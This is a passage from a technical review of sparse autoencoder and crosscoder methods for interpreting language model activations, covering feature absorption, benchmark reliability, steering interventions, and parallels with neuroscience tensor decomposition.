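A general latent can fail to activate on cases that a more specific latent covers, which researchers call absorption. For example, a latent for words that begin with L may not activate on "lion" because the latent for "lion" already includes the direction for beginning with L. The error is the opposite of a false transient in calcium imaging, which adds activity that doesn't belong to a neuron. Absorption is hard to notice because the texts that activate the general latent most strongly all fit its label. Finding the missing cases requires an independent label, which in this example is the first letter of each word.

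In one benchmark, larger dictionaries made absorption worse in every design except Matryoshka autoencoders, which use nested sets of latents. In Gemma 2 2B, this design reduced the absorption score for first letters from 0.49 to 0.05 but lowered explained variance by two percentage points. It had no clear advantage in the board-game models, so the benefit may not extend to every kind of feature.

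Researchers can use known features to test both autoencoders and the benchmarks that score them. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audits a widely used set of benchmarks and recommends abandoning two of them. One of the two is meant to measure whether removing a few latents removes an unwanted correlation. Shi and colleagues report that this benchmark ranked a dictionary of 4,096 true directions, with exactly correct values, below 11 of 35 trained autoencoders.

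### Does changing a latent have the predicted effect?

Templeton and colleagues treat a latent's label as two claims: that the concept is present whenever the latent is active, and that changing the latent changes the model's behaviour accordingly. In Claude 3 Sonnet, they found latents for which both claims held, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. They chose their main examples for having straightforward interpretations, so the examples don't show that most latents are like this.

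A successful edit is weaker evidence when the method can search for the latents to change. One test replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", using training to select which ones to swap, and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan while keeping other facts about it. In Gemma 2 2B, fully trained autoencoders scored 0.72–0.74, those with frozen random directions scored 0.57–0.62, and the soft-frozen version scored up to 0.78. The sentence-completion test on GPT-2 small, which limits how many latents can change, distinguished trained from frozen directions much more clearly.

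Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, report that partly suppressing latents removes a concept more precisely than partly suppressing the model's own neurons. This is evidence that latents improve on neurons, but Wu and colleagues' negative result on steering came from comparing latents with stronger methods.

Interventions also show that variance can be a poor guide to what affects a model's output. Braun and colleagues found that a standard autoencoder used 593 latents for the region around one high-variance direction in a language model. Disrupting that direction at tokens after the first barely changed the output. An autoencoder trained to preserve the model's output and its activations in later layers used only two latents for the same region. Condition-independent activity poses a similar problem in brain recordings.

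The part of the activations that a dictionary fails to reconstruct can also matter. Marks and colleagues (2025) traced how Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 100 latents accounted for most of the behaviour, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. But removing the autoencoders' reconstruction errors severely disrupted the model, so the explanation depended on errors that nobody had interpreted.

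### Can a third index help?

TCA gets its uniqueness from a third data index, and model activations offer several candidates, such as layers or training steps. Williams and colleagues used training trials when they applied TCA to a small recurrent network. For language models, the closest relative among dictionary methods is the crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024. It describes the activations of all layers with one set of latents:

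x(n, ℓ, k) ≈ Σᵣ z(k, r) · D(n, ℓ, r)

Here n is the unit, ℓ the layer and k the token. Each crosscoder latent has one strength per token and a separate direction for every layer. This is the same form as a trial-slicing component in sliceTCA, with tokens in place of trials and layers in place of time. The extra layer index therefore does not help determine the axes, and the crosscoder still relies on sparsity for that.

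TCA would require each latent to keep one direction and change only in strength from layer to layer. The crosscoder results suggest that this is often false, since many latents' directions drifted between layers. Kruskal's condition would also guarantee uniqueness for at most N + L − 2 components, where N is the number of units and L the number of layers. For Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions and 26 layers, the limit is 2,328 components, barely more than the number of dimensions. A decomposition can still be unique without meeting the condition.

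Sharing latents across layers still has practical advantages. On an 18-layer model, a crosscoder reached a lower training loss than separate autoencoders with the same total number of latents. With large computing budgets, however, it needed about twice as much computation to reach the same loss.

### What differs between the two fields?

Unlimited data removes noise, but ambiguity can remain, since some latents were still unstable with ten billion tokens. Access to the network is a more important advantage than unlimited data. Researchers can run the same input twice, with and without a change to one latent, and attribute the whole difference to that change. They can also give the network random weights, whereas neuroscientists have to imitate an unstructured brain with surrogate data.

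Neuroscientists have an advantage in experimental design because they can�balance the combinations of stimuli and decisions in at least some experiments. Researchers usually train autoencoders on text, where features occur together in whatever proportions people write them. They can also write balanced prompts for a language model, and the sentence-completion task shows how useful these are for testing a dictionary.

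Some combinations of conditions, however, are impossible in any design. No text can contain the word "lion" without a word that begins with L, so the table of conditions for demixed PCA would have an empty cell. In an artificial network, researchers can fill that cell by editing the activation directly, for example by removing the first-letter direction and leaving the rest of "lion" in place. But the model may never encounter such an activation in normal use, so researchers may learn little from its response about how it normally handles the word.
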